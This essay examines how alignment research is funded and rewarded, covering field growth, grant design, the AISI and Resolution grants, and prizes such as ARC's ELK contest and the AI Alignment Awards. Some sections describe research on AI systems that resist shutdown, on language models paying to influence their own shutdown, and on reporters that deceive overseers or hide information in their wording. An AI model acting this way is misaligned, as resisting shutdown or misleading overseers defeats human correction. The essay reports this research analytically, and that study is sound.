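In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to already famous work, and the same papers tended to remain the most cited. Chu and Evans argue that researchers in large fields have trouble getting published, read or cited unless they build on well-known work. A new paper rarely becomes prominent by slowly gaining readers. Their hypothesis, according to *It's all too much* (Physics Today, 2021), is that researchers faced with too many papers stop judging each one on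 its merits and instead compare it with established ideas.

If this is right, a larger field could produce more papers while its researchers change their minds less often. But growth and age are hard to separate. Chu and Evans say in the supplement to their paper that the passage of time could explain both the larger number of papers and the concentrated citations. A small new field may try many approaches, settle on a productive one and then grow because it works. In that case the same papers would remain the most cited because people had found a good foundation.

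Citation counts don't show whether a famous paper is a good foundation or a dogma. Researchers cite famous papers out of habit or to satisfy reviewers, and they often stop citing an idea once everyone takes it for granted. A field could therefore replace its central theory while the same papers remained the most cited, or get a new set of famous papers every few years without learning much. Chu and Evans have good evidence that attention becomes more concentrated as fields grow, but much weaker evidence that progress in understanding slows.

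*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, suggests that useful tools may escape the problem if a small laboratory can check them. Its examples are deep learning and CRISPR, a method of editing genes. New theories would have a harder time, because their success depends more on persuading colleagues. This is one blogger's opinion, but it fits the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Researchers with a better tool for finding bugs in a model can convince others by using it to find bugs. Someone who thinks most of the field has misunderstood what alignment requires has no such test to offer, and may have more people to persuade in a larger field.

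### The size and spread of the alignment field

Alignment is far smaller than the fields in these studies. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that organisations working on AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research, which includes alignment, and another 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022 he had estimated about 300 for technical research.

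Some of that doubling may come from a more complete list of organisations. McAleese fitted a trend of 21% growth a year to his newer data, which would double the field in a little over three and a half years. If λ were 0.75 and nothing else changed, the output of ideas would grow by about 15% a year.

The count leaves out many people. One critic pointed out that researchers in universities and Chinese institutes often work on safety without belonging to a self-described safety group, and McAleese agreed that his figures were a proxy for the size of the field. He used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated staff numbers from their websites. Other errors inflate the count. Apart Research, for instance, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

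McAleese assigned each organisation to one research direction. Adding up the technical groups that were still active gives this rough picture:

| Direction | What it mainly involves | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | Mostly experiments across several topics, including oversight and robustness | 210 |
| Interpretability | Studying how models work internally | 122 |
| Evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 100 |
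| Language model safety | Making language models behave as intended | 82 |
| Reinforcement learning safety | Safety of systems that learn from rewards | 29 |
| AI security | Protecting AI systems from attack and misuse | 21 |
| AI control | Limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | Aligning systems that interact with each other | 11 |
| Agent foundations | Basic theory of goal-directed agents | 8 |
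| Other theory | Theoretical research and provably safe AI | 5 |
| Everything else | Forecasting, interdisciplinary work and small specialities | 25 |

On these figures, about 2% of the technical field worked at groups in the two theory categories. Including Timaeus and Simplex, two interpretability groups that rely heavily on mathematical theory, raises the share to just under 4%. Agent foundations had also shrunk. McAleese recorded that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had about ten people in that area, ended its technical work in 2024, and he listed it as an advocacy group from then on.

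The field may soon grow much faster than 21% a year. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research programmes in 2026, about twice McAleese's count of technical and non-technical workers combined. Many of them will not stay in the field, and some already work in it. But Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. If even half of these graduates found jobs in the field at once, estimates of λ based on decades of steady growth could be too optimistic for alignment.

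### Whether the laboratories have narrowed too far

How much crowding a field suffers depends partly on how its researchers divide the work. Spreading out increases output only when there are several approaches worth trying. Suppose λ is 0.75 within each research direction, and 600 people all work on the same one. If they split evenly among four equally promising directions that don't overlap, their total output rises by about 41%. If the other three directions turn out to be worthless, the split lowers their output by about 65%.

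The founders of Resolution, which plans to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, write that most safety research at the big AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They blame the pressure to do urgent work on the systems that companies are building now, and they worry about the same pressure at Resolution.

The founders know the subject well. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, is chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. But they are raising $100–150 million for an alternative, and they offer the claim as a belief, without figures. McAleese's count can't test it because he put all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability and all 15 of OpenAI's under language model safety, although both companies work on more than one approach. Showing a collapse would also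 require a history of how each company divided its staff, which he doesn't give.

The count does support the weaker claim that if the companies neglect theory, outside groups are not making up for it, because so few people work on theory anywhere. OpenAI's decision to fund outside conceptual work as a hedge also suggests that the company sees some risk in relying on today's dominant methods. The field does, however, cover subjects as different as interpretability and AI control, though it may be less varied than it seems, since groups with different labels can share an assumption. A better test would be to sort each company's projects over several years by the assumptions they depend on.

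Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, which could be several times the number of theorists in McAleese's count. But its first researchers come from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, so at first it mostly moves people who already work on alignment between organisations. The founders acknowledge that hiring experienced researchers may worsen the shortage of people able to start other organisations, and they do not currently plan to train juniors who need much mentoring.

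## Grants: how much, how fast and with how much freedom

Resolution soon raised more money than it had sought. In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to it. Whether funding on that scale speeds up alignment research depends on the amount, but also on how quickly funders decide, how long they keep paying, and how far they let researchers depart from their original plans.

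Most of the evidence on grant size, speed and freedom comes from fields such as biology and medicine, where wrong results are easier to expose than in alignment. Funders also tend to change several grant terms at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the outcome.

### Freedom to fail

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them. They thought the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail, and advised him to drop it. The NIH gave him the grant anyway, and he spent most of his effort on the third project. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. Capecchi later called his decision to focus on that project a big gamble, because the NIH would have stopped his funding if he hadn't produced strong results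 by the renewal date.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tested whether gentler terms lead more scientists to take such gambles. They compared the NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a particular project. HHMI, which says it funds "people, not projects", usually appoints a scientist for five years and lets them change direction at any time. Anyone who loses the appointment gets two more years of money while they look for another funder.

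HHMI is also lenient at first. About 15% of the scientists in the study lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of those who remained lost it at the second. How much they had published affected their chances only at the second review.

This comparison is hard to make fairly because HHMI picks outstanding scientists, who would probably do well with any funder. Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed other grants, mainly from the NIH. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from career stage, past funding, highly cited papers and similar details. They left out four HHMI scientists whose records were too good to match and 45 prize winners who had hardly any chance of an appointment.

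They then gave the most weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI scientists and compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date. Waldinger had made a similar comparison of German departments before and after the expulsions.

HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the matched group and nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1% of their field. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that did worse, by citations, than anything they had written before their appointment. Their later papers covered newer topics and overlapped less with their earlier work.

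The extra failures are important because choosing better scientists should produce more successes, not more failures. But Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people already about to try something new. HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. Because HHMI combined freedom with longer support, better feedback and more money, the study can't isolate the effect of freedom.

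The two groups did about equally well for the first three years. HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder who checked after three would have concluded that the programme made no difference.

Gustavo Manso, one of the co-authors, had earlier worked out a theory of why such terms might help. A funder who wants people to explore should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. The theory assumes that the funder can recognise success. An HHMI panel reads a scientist's five best papers from the past five years, in a field where other laboratories can repeat the experiments. A panel reading five conceptual papers on alignment would have to rely much more on its own opinion, so it might keep funding a mistaken idea for ten years or end a good one at the second review.

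A longer grant may not be enough to make researchers take more risks. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured academics more willing to take risks. Few people at alignment non-profits have that kind of job security, so an extra year of funding might change little if they expect to be looking for work when it ends.

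When asked about hypothetical grants, the academics also said they would be less concerned with speed if the grants were longer or larger. Myers and Tham took this as a sign that much of the racing in science is for money. If the same holds for real grants, a funder who wants results soon faces a trade-off, because researchers with secure funding may work more carefully but take longer.

### Deciding within days

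In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, worried that the NIH was responding too slowly to Covid-19. According to Fortune (2023), they came up with an alternative, Fast Grants, in a five-minute phone call. It opened about ten days later.

Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* describes a grant program that let scientists ask for $10,000 to $500,000. Reviewers decided within 48 hours, while the NIH normally took at least three months. Winners could spend the money as they liked, but they had to post their papers publicly without waiting for peer review.

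The organisers could decide so quickly partly because they had restricted who could apply. Applicants had to be already leading Covid-19 research, and their work had to be able to help within six months. Even so, the organisers expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in a week, according to RealKM (2021). During 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants. The average grant was roughly $190,000 if they gave all the money away. About one in fifteen applications succeeded, or fewer if many more arrived after the first week.

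In *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Marginal Revolution, 2021), Cowen reported a survey of the grant winners. Of those who answered, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. One winner was the Yale team that developed SalivaDirect, a Covid spit test. The team had been unable to get money in time from Yale's own School of Public Health.

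A survey like this is weak evidence, for much the same reasons as the surveys of MATS alumni. The winners could not know whether someone else would have funded them a month later, and they had reason to be grateful to the people asking. Another laboratory might also have produced an equally good test.

The organisers rejected thousands of applicants, so they could have compared those who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one, to see how many of the rejected applicants did the work anyway and how much later.

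Even so, speed probably made a difference in the pandemic, because a test that arrived six months late might have been of little use. Quick decisions were also less risky than usual, because the grants were fairly small and people would soon find out if a test didn't work. Alignment funders often have the same reason to hurry, but they may take longer to discover their mistakes.

### Narrowly winning and narrowly losing

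There is better evidence on the effect of winning a grant at all. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. The main Dutch research council offers these grants of €250,000 to people who have recently finished a PhD. Reviewers score the applications, and the council funds only those above a cutoff score.

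| Outcome | Narrowly lost | Narrowly won |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Later won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, applicants who had narrowly won had received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who had just missed out, not counting the original €250,000. But Bol and colleagues found no sign that winning led to more papers or citations.

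Part of the gap arose because people who lost once tended not to apply again. By the table's figures, narrow winners who applied again also succeeded more often, at about 44% against 25% for narrow losers. Later reviewers may have treated the first grant as proof of ability, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals. Either way, a nearly random decision early in a career affected who got money for years afterwards, with no visible benefit to the research.

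This result seems to conflict with the HHMI study, which found a large effect on output using a less reliable method. Both could be right, because the Dutch researchers were borderline candidates who had just finished their PhDs and received a single grant of moderate size, while HHMI gave established stars many years of support. But the matching in the HHMI study may also have failed to account for something that the judges saw.

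The Dutch figures may understate the effect of a grant in alignment. Most Dutch applicants who narrowly missed a grant could carry on with research, since Bol and colleagues found that leaving academia did not explain why they applied less often afterwards. An independent alignment researcher who loses a grant may have no other salary. Funders could at least adopt one of Bol and colleagues' suggestions and tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came. This costs nothing and might persuade some good people to try again.

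### Sixty projects from an open competition

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a grant fund for alignment on 30 July 2025, with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. In the launch notice, *The Alignment Project*, AISI said grants would typically be £50,000 to £1 million and invited people who had never worked on alignment to apply.

AISI planned to move quickly. Researchers had until 10 September to send in a short expression of interest, and AISI would choose a shortlist within a week. Shortlisted researchers would then spend four weeks improving their proposals with an adviser's help and hear the result in November.

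UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It announced the awards on 20 February 2026, about three months after its planned decision date, though the winners may have heard sooner. By then OpenAI, Microsoft and other new backers had helped raise the available money to £27 million. If AISI spends all of it on these projects, they will get an average of £450,000 each.

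AISI rejected about seven in eight applicants at the first stage, based on a brief outline, then funded nearly 60% of those who wrote a full proposal. This spared hundreds of people from writing long applications that would have failed. But anyone with an unusual idea had to convey it in the outline, and reviewers had little time to think about it if they kept to the timetable.

The winners include people from outside the field. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying theories of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a way to make the results of AI training more predictable. Newcomers may bring ideas that alignment researchers would not have had, but they may also need time to learn which problems matter.

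OpenAI describes its £5.6 million contribution as a way to fund more projects that AISI's reviewers had already approved. If so, AISI had more projects it considered good enough than it could fund, at least until the new backers joined.

The fund has not kept up the pace. In February, DSIT, the department that oversees AISI, promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By mid-August, AISI said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. This may be partly because some members of the AISI team that ran the first round co-founded Resolution.

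A gap like this is particularly bad for people who narrowly missed out in the first round and would have been ready to reapply. It also makes it harder for an economist or physicist to plan a move into alignment, because they can't know whether there will be money when their first grant ends.

### The $160 million grant

Resolution announced its grant in the week of 10 July 2026, according to Pirate Wires (2026), about a month after it launched. Coefficient Giving promised $108 million outright. The other $52 million depends on what Resolution calls "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Resolution has not said how many people it must hire or how much computing it must need to receive it. It also has not said how many years the grant is meant to last, so outsiders can't work out what each year of research will cost.

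Both conditions concern what goes into the research. Coefficient Giving may hold back money if Resolution cannot find enough good people, but the published terms do not tie any of it to results. That gives the researchers a lot of freedom to change course, much as HHMI does, and avoids rewarding them for hitting a target that turns out to be a poor measure of progress. But a research organisation can hire well and use a lot of computing power without learning much about alignment.

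The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmed grant. This was part of a wider change at the funder. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder gave $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder approved $10 million for an institute led by the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first talking to him.

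Coefficient Giving wants to make grants quickly, mainly because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and because it expects much more philanthropic money to reach the field soon. It wants organisations to have grown enough by then to use that money well. Hiring and planning take time, and later funding can't make up for a late start, so it considers a grant today worth more than the same grant in two years.

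### Many small grants or one large one

The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. Resolution's grant is more than four times as large. The guaranteed part alone would pay for about 180 projects of the average size AISI funded.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $36 million for 60 projects | $160 million for one organisation, a third of it conditional |
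| Selection | Open competition with more than 800 applicants | Direct talks with the founders |
| Time taken | Five months from first deadline to public announcement | Six weeks from first conversation to confirmation |
| Freedom | Money for the project in the proposal | The organisation chooses its own projects |

The best argument for many small grants is that nobody knows which approach will work. Even experienced people seem to predict research success poorly, judging by the senior researcher who looked back on 60 newcomers and the mentors who rated MATS fellows. A funder who spreads money across 60 teams can be wrong about most of them and still back a good one. OpenAI supports outside research as a hedge for the same reason. Bol and colleagues also ask whether smaller grants to more people would be fairer without being less efficient, especially where equipment is cheap. That is true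 of much theoretical work on alignment, but not of experiments with large models.

However, the same reviewers chose all sixty grants and may have turned down every proposal that conflicted with an assumption they shared, so the grants may not be independent bets. Using several panels with different views would add more variety than making more grants.

Large grants save grantmakers time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years, but that most of that money is held up because they rely on a tiny number of advisers. The post is a job advertisement, so its author had a reason to stress the shortage, but the arithmetic supports the point. To give away $1 billion in a year through grants of the size AISI made, Coefficient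 Giving would need to make more than 1,600 of them.

A large organisation can also do things that 60 small teams would struggle with. Resolution's founders expect that, for long periods, only organisations with strong security will have access to the most advanced AI models, and such security would be expensive for each small team to set up separately. They also think that researchers will make more progress if they work closely together, and that a single large organisation will find it easier to raise the much bigger sums the founders may want later. That last argument is about raising money and doesn't show that the research would be better.

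Resolution will diversify its research to some extent. Its founders plan to give a handful of research directors "substantial autonomy" over their subjects and hiring, and a small share of the grant is for other groups. But every director will report to Geoffrey Irving. If he and Coefficient Giving are both wrong about what alignment needs, having several teams inside the organisation may not help much.

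A large grant also increases the risk that the organisation will hire people who could have started other organisations. Resolution's founders acknowledge this risk. A funder could reduce it by starting with modest grants and increasing them for teams that do well. Start-up investors often do this, but they can use sales to judge progress. An alignment funder has to judge whether a team's theory has become more convincing, and may find it easier to count how many people the team has hired.

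It would help to know how earlier grants turned out, but AISI's announcement describes the projects it chose, and Coefficient Giving's account reports amounts and speed, which the funder calls a proxy for finding good opportunities. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says that organisations such as the safety group Redwood Research would clearly not exist without philanthropy. He is probably right, but their staff would have done other work, perhaps at an AI company, so his claim doesn't show how much alignment research gained.

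AISI could start to gather better evidence by comparing the 60 teams it funded with the 41 shortlisted teams it turned down. It could record how reviewers ranked the teams, then ask experts who don't know which ones got money to judge what each had produced. With so few teams, the share doing good work would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points between the two groups for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison would also be fair only for teams ranked close to the funding cutoff, so the usable groups would be even smaller.

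Pooling results from several funders would give a larger sample, but it wouldn't make the results arrive sooner. If alignment grants take as long to show benefits as HHMI's did, the benefits of AISI's first round would not appear until 2030 or later. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may have arrived by then, so it will have to commit most of its money before anyone knows whether the earlier grants worked.

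## Prizes and open contests

A grant pays researchers before they start, so the funder has to guess who will do good work. A prize pays for a finished result, and usually anyone may enter, so the funder doesn't need to know in advance which people or approaches will succeed. But somebody has to recognise a good answer, and that may be the hardest part in a hard-to-test field.

In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument that could measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem with a clock in the 1750s. Officials could test the clock by sending it on a voyage to a port whose longitude they already knew. But *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that Harrison had to wait until 1773 because of a dispute over the conditions, and then got only part of the money.

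A method of overseeing a superintelligence can't be tested on such a voyage. Judges would have to award the prize based on an argument, and if they shared the entrant's mistake, they would reward a flawed method. Organisers can instead reward something narrower that they can check, such as a theorem or a benchmark score, but then they have to decide whether it matters.

### Prizes for farm machinery

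Brunt and colleagues studied the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave for new farm machines between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines, and the society made 1,986 awards. It usually announced a year ahead which kinds of machine it would reward, and its engineers then tested the entries. At the plough trials, they measured how much force each plough needed and how long a team took to work a given area. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal because none of the sheaf-binding machines worked well enough. A year later they gave it to an improved version of one of those machines.

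From 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. This created a natural experiment, because the timing of the prizes no longer depended on how quickly each kind of machine was advancing. Without the rotation, a simple comparison could mislead, because the society might have offered prizes for the machines that were already improving fastest.

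Brunt and colleagues found that prizes increased both entries and patents in the chosen categories, with even larger effects in the rotation years. Inventors did not seem to be just switching from one kind of machine to another. Medals had more effect than money. The cash covered, on average, only about a third of the price of a winner's machine, but the society's approval was powerful advertising.

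Patents are an incomplete measure, because inventors patented only about a fifth of the machines they entered. Patenting also peaked in the year of the show, so some inventors may only have finished their machines sooner. That would still speed up research, but by less than it appears from the number of patents.

The Royal Society of Arts had less success with its prizes. It initially refused to reward patented inventions, and *Prestige and Profit*, a study by the economic historian Zorina Khan, found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The society eventually called its efforts "futile". The agricultural society accepted patented machines, so its entrants did not have to choose between a patent and a prize. An alignment contest could likewise miss good ideas if people can do better by taking them to an AI company or a grantmaker.

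### What happens after the award

Many scientific prizes honour past work, but they may still affect what other researchers do next. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) used data on more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines to compare topics associated with a prize to similar topics without one. Over the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers and attracted 37% more newcomers than the comparison topics. Differences in funding did not explain the growth.

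As with HHMI's appointments, the judges may just have been good at spotting topics that were about to grow. More papers on one topic may also mean fewer on related ones. The study is decent evidence that prizes shift researchers' attention, but that helps only if the committee picks a topic that deserves it.

Prizes can also change what the winners do. The Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, goes every four years to mathematicians no older than 40. In *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), Borjas and Doran compared medallists with contenders who had won other major prizes but not the medal. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards the medallists published less than the contenders and more often worked on subjects that were new to them.

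That could be good or bad for mathematics. A medallist who spends three years learning another subject will publish less, and may or may not contribute anything valuable to it. The study also doesn't measure the extra work young mathematicians may do in the hope of winning. Scientists with HHMI's flexible funding also moved to new topics, but they published more, perhaps because they still had reviews to pass.

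### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, ran a contest on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose an AI system receives video of a diamond in a room and predicts what the camera will show next. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake picture in front of the lens, the video looks normal, but the system's internal calculations may still reflect the theft. ARC wanted a way to train a second component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions about the room truthfully.

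The difficulty is that two very different reporters could do equally well in training. One translates the system's internal state into plain answers. The other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the person is fooled, and in those cases the people training the reporter don't know the right answer either.

Under the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win without being a full solution. It won at least $5,000 if it withstood all the counterexamples ARC had already published, which were imagined situations in which known training methods would produce the wrong reporter. A sufficiently promising idea that ARC had not considered could win $50,000.

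Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The truthful reporter gives different answers when the diamond is there and when it is gone, while the untruthful one gives the same answer in both cases. But a bad reporter could vary its answers without being truthful, by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. ARC had already listed that counterexample, so the best of these entries got only an honourable mention.

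A more popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped another AI system with some task. A bad reporter could still earn this reward by hiding information in its choice of words, so some entrants restricted the wording and required answers to be consistent with each other. ARC could defeat these versions only by assuming that the reporter could hide information in details nobody could check, such as what was happening on the far side of the moon. It considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded these versions prizes.

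The rule made part of a fuzzy task more clear-cut, since judges only had to check whether an entry survived a known list of objections. They still had to decide when a counterexample was new. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* acknowledges "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Winning a prize also didn't mean a proposal worked. When ARC announced the winners, it described a counterexample to each family of winning proposals, although it wasn't sure that all of these situations could arise in practice.

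ARC received 197 proposals. It was pleased with their quality and said several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen, but most proposals explored approaches it had already considered. Sixteen winning individuals or teams proposed versions of the same idea about helping another AI system. Economists worry about this kind of duplication in growing fields, and an open contest encourages it because entrants work separately on the same question.

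None of the winning proposals seems to have become a research programme. The Alignment Research Center later published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, on an open problem it called central to its approach to ELK. The paper is about how to reason when two quantities have no known connection, which is not one of the families of ideas that won prizes.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards, which announced their winners in 2023, ran contests on two problems. The first was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The second was the shutdown problem, or how to design capable agents that don't resist being switched off. Open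 Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $75,000 to support the shutdown contest.

The organisers mainly wanted people who had never worked on alignment. Entrants first sent a 500-word summary, and the organisers often asked those with promising ideas for a longer version. They set no precise marking criteria because they thought researchers had not yet defined either problem well enough.

The judges' comments in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* show that they rewarded understanding and new ideas as well as results. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for an entry on goal misgeneralisation. The judge John Wentworth didn't find its proposal "particularly promising", but he was impressed by how well Ruthenis understood the problem. Another winner had an idea that was new to Wentworth but had done little technical work on it. The entries on shutdown included more definite results.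 Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that no agent can satisfy two attractive conditions at once without having circular preferences.

Some machine-learning researchers thought the judges were the wrong people to attract outsiders. One critic skimmed the four judges' publication records and found only one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference among them. Farmers trusted the agricultural society's medals because its engineers had tested the machines. An alignment prize can give a newcomer similar credibility only if employers and other researchers trust the judges.

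Both contests paid much less than their largest advertised prize:

| | ELK contest | AI Alignment Awards |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 197 | 118 |
| Main prizes | 32 | 7 |
| Honourable mentions | 24 | 5 |
| Total awarded | $274,000 | $66,000 |
| Largest prize offered | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Largest prize awarded | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Average per entry | about $1,390 | about $560 |

These averages matter because entrants do the work before they know whether anyone will pay them. Someone who considered entering an earlier alignment prize expected a winning entry to take about a month. If ELK entries took that long, the average entry earned less than a quarter of the monthly stipend that MATS now offers. People with savings, or with a job that allows time for research, can more easily take that risk.

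### From a contest entry to experiments

The largest AI Alignment Award, $16,000, went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an entry on shutdown. He proved that, under fairly weak conditions, useful agents will often try either to prevent or to cause their own shutdown. He then looked for a condition that designers could safely drop. He proposed building agents with no preference between being shut down earlier and later, even if one of these outcomes became slightly better.

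Thornley developed both parts further. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), published in *Philosophical Studies*, contains an expanded set of theorems. An online post, also called *The Shutdown Problem*, explains the proposed solution, and Thornley described it as shorter than his contest entry. Thornley and colleagues then used the solution to train simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to more advanced learning methods and a language model in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

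Their agents collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid repeatedly but can't remember how long its earlier games lasted. To discourage it from always choosing the same length, the researchers multiply its reward by:

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*)

Here *i* is the number of the current game, *a* is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant that the researchers set at 0.9 for the grid agents. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in each of the first two games. In the third game, choosing the long one again multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing the short one multiplies it by about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember its choices, its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

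Cullen and colleagues tested the agents on grids they had not seen in training. On average, the agents collected about three-quarters of the coin value available for the length they chose, 11 to 18% more than conventionally trained agents. They chose between lengths fairly randomly, scoring about 0.76 on a scale where an even split scores 1. The language model did better on both measures, though it only had to choose among five written options. In a post with the same title, the researchers describe a harder test in which four language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. The new training reduced the share of answers in which the models chose to pay by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with conventional training.

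In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that such agents give up too much. In one grid that Cullen and colleagues used, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short game or press the button and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent would learn to press the button and get 4 every time. The new kind presses it half the time and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the new kind would average 51 instead of 100. Yet both agents get full marks for usefulness, because the researchers compare each result only with the best possible result for a game of the same length.

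Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They reply that the random choice applies when an agent knows exactly how long each option will last. In a less predictable world, Thornley's theory implies that the agent would act as if it couldn't change its chance of being shut down, and would otherwise pursue its goals normally. Such an agent could be quite useful for many tasks, but it would still pass up benefits that depend on running longer. Whether this limitation is acceptable depends partly on how likely advanced systems are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the existing evidence that they would is weak.

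Three years after the award, specialists still disagree about whether the winning solution is good. The judges could recognise careful work on an important question, but they could not have settled in 2023 whether the solution was good.

### Ideas and recruits

Thornley's entry is the clearest case of a contest idea that somebody took further, but the contest may have had little to do with that. He also spent part of 2023 on a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, so he had time and support to work on the problem even without the contest. Another winning entry, by Ethan Perez and three others, reused the abstract of a paper that researchers at Anthropic had released in December 2022, so the prize can hardly have led to that paper.

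ARC said a major purpose of its contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so it would be unfair to judge it only by the new ideas it produced. Some winners, such as Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, were already established in the field, while others were closer to the newcomers ARC hoped for. Adam Jermyn, then an astrophysicist, and Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics, won prizes and later worked on alignment at Anthropic. Ruthenis won a prize from ARC before winning one from the AI Alignment Awards. These cases suggest that contests can help identify capable people, though, as with fellowships, some of them would probably have entered the field anyway.

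An earlier series, the AI Alignment Prize, had trouble keeping newcomers. It drew about 30 fewer entries in its fourth round than in its first. In the comments on the announcement of the fourth-round winners, one participant suggested that beginners had given up after seeing how polished the winning entries were. Someone else had noticed that nobody who won any of the prize's 16 awards seemed to have a full-time job outside alignment.

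ARC could find out more by looking up what its entrants did next, including those who won nothing. Comparing winners with entrants who narrowly missed out would detect only a very large effect, because there were only 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. It would also miss the benefit to anyone who learned enough from writing a losing entry to pursue alignment research.

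## Turning vague questions into checkable ones

The judges of the alignment contests often had to rely on their own opinion, because the field has few tests that expose bad answers. Some other fields once had the same problem and built tests. Cryptographers defined security in a way that allowed proofs. Speech and protein researchers scored rival programs against hidden answers, consciousness researchers agreed in advance to experiments that could count against their theories, and mathematicians used computers to check their proofs. Each of these tests settled some questions but checked something slightly different from what people wanted to know.

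### Defining secure encryption

Until the early 1980s, cryptographers had no precise account of what made a cipher secure. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, told Communications of the ACM that much of the earlier work was heuristic. Security is tricky, he said, because designers have to show that somebody else can't do something. A cipher that hides most of a message may still reveal the one word that matters. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public-key cipher like RSA, so if the same message always produces the same encrypted text, an eavesdropper who expects either "buy" or "sell" can encrypt both words and see which one matches.

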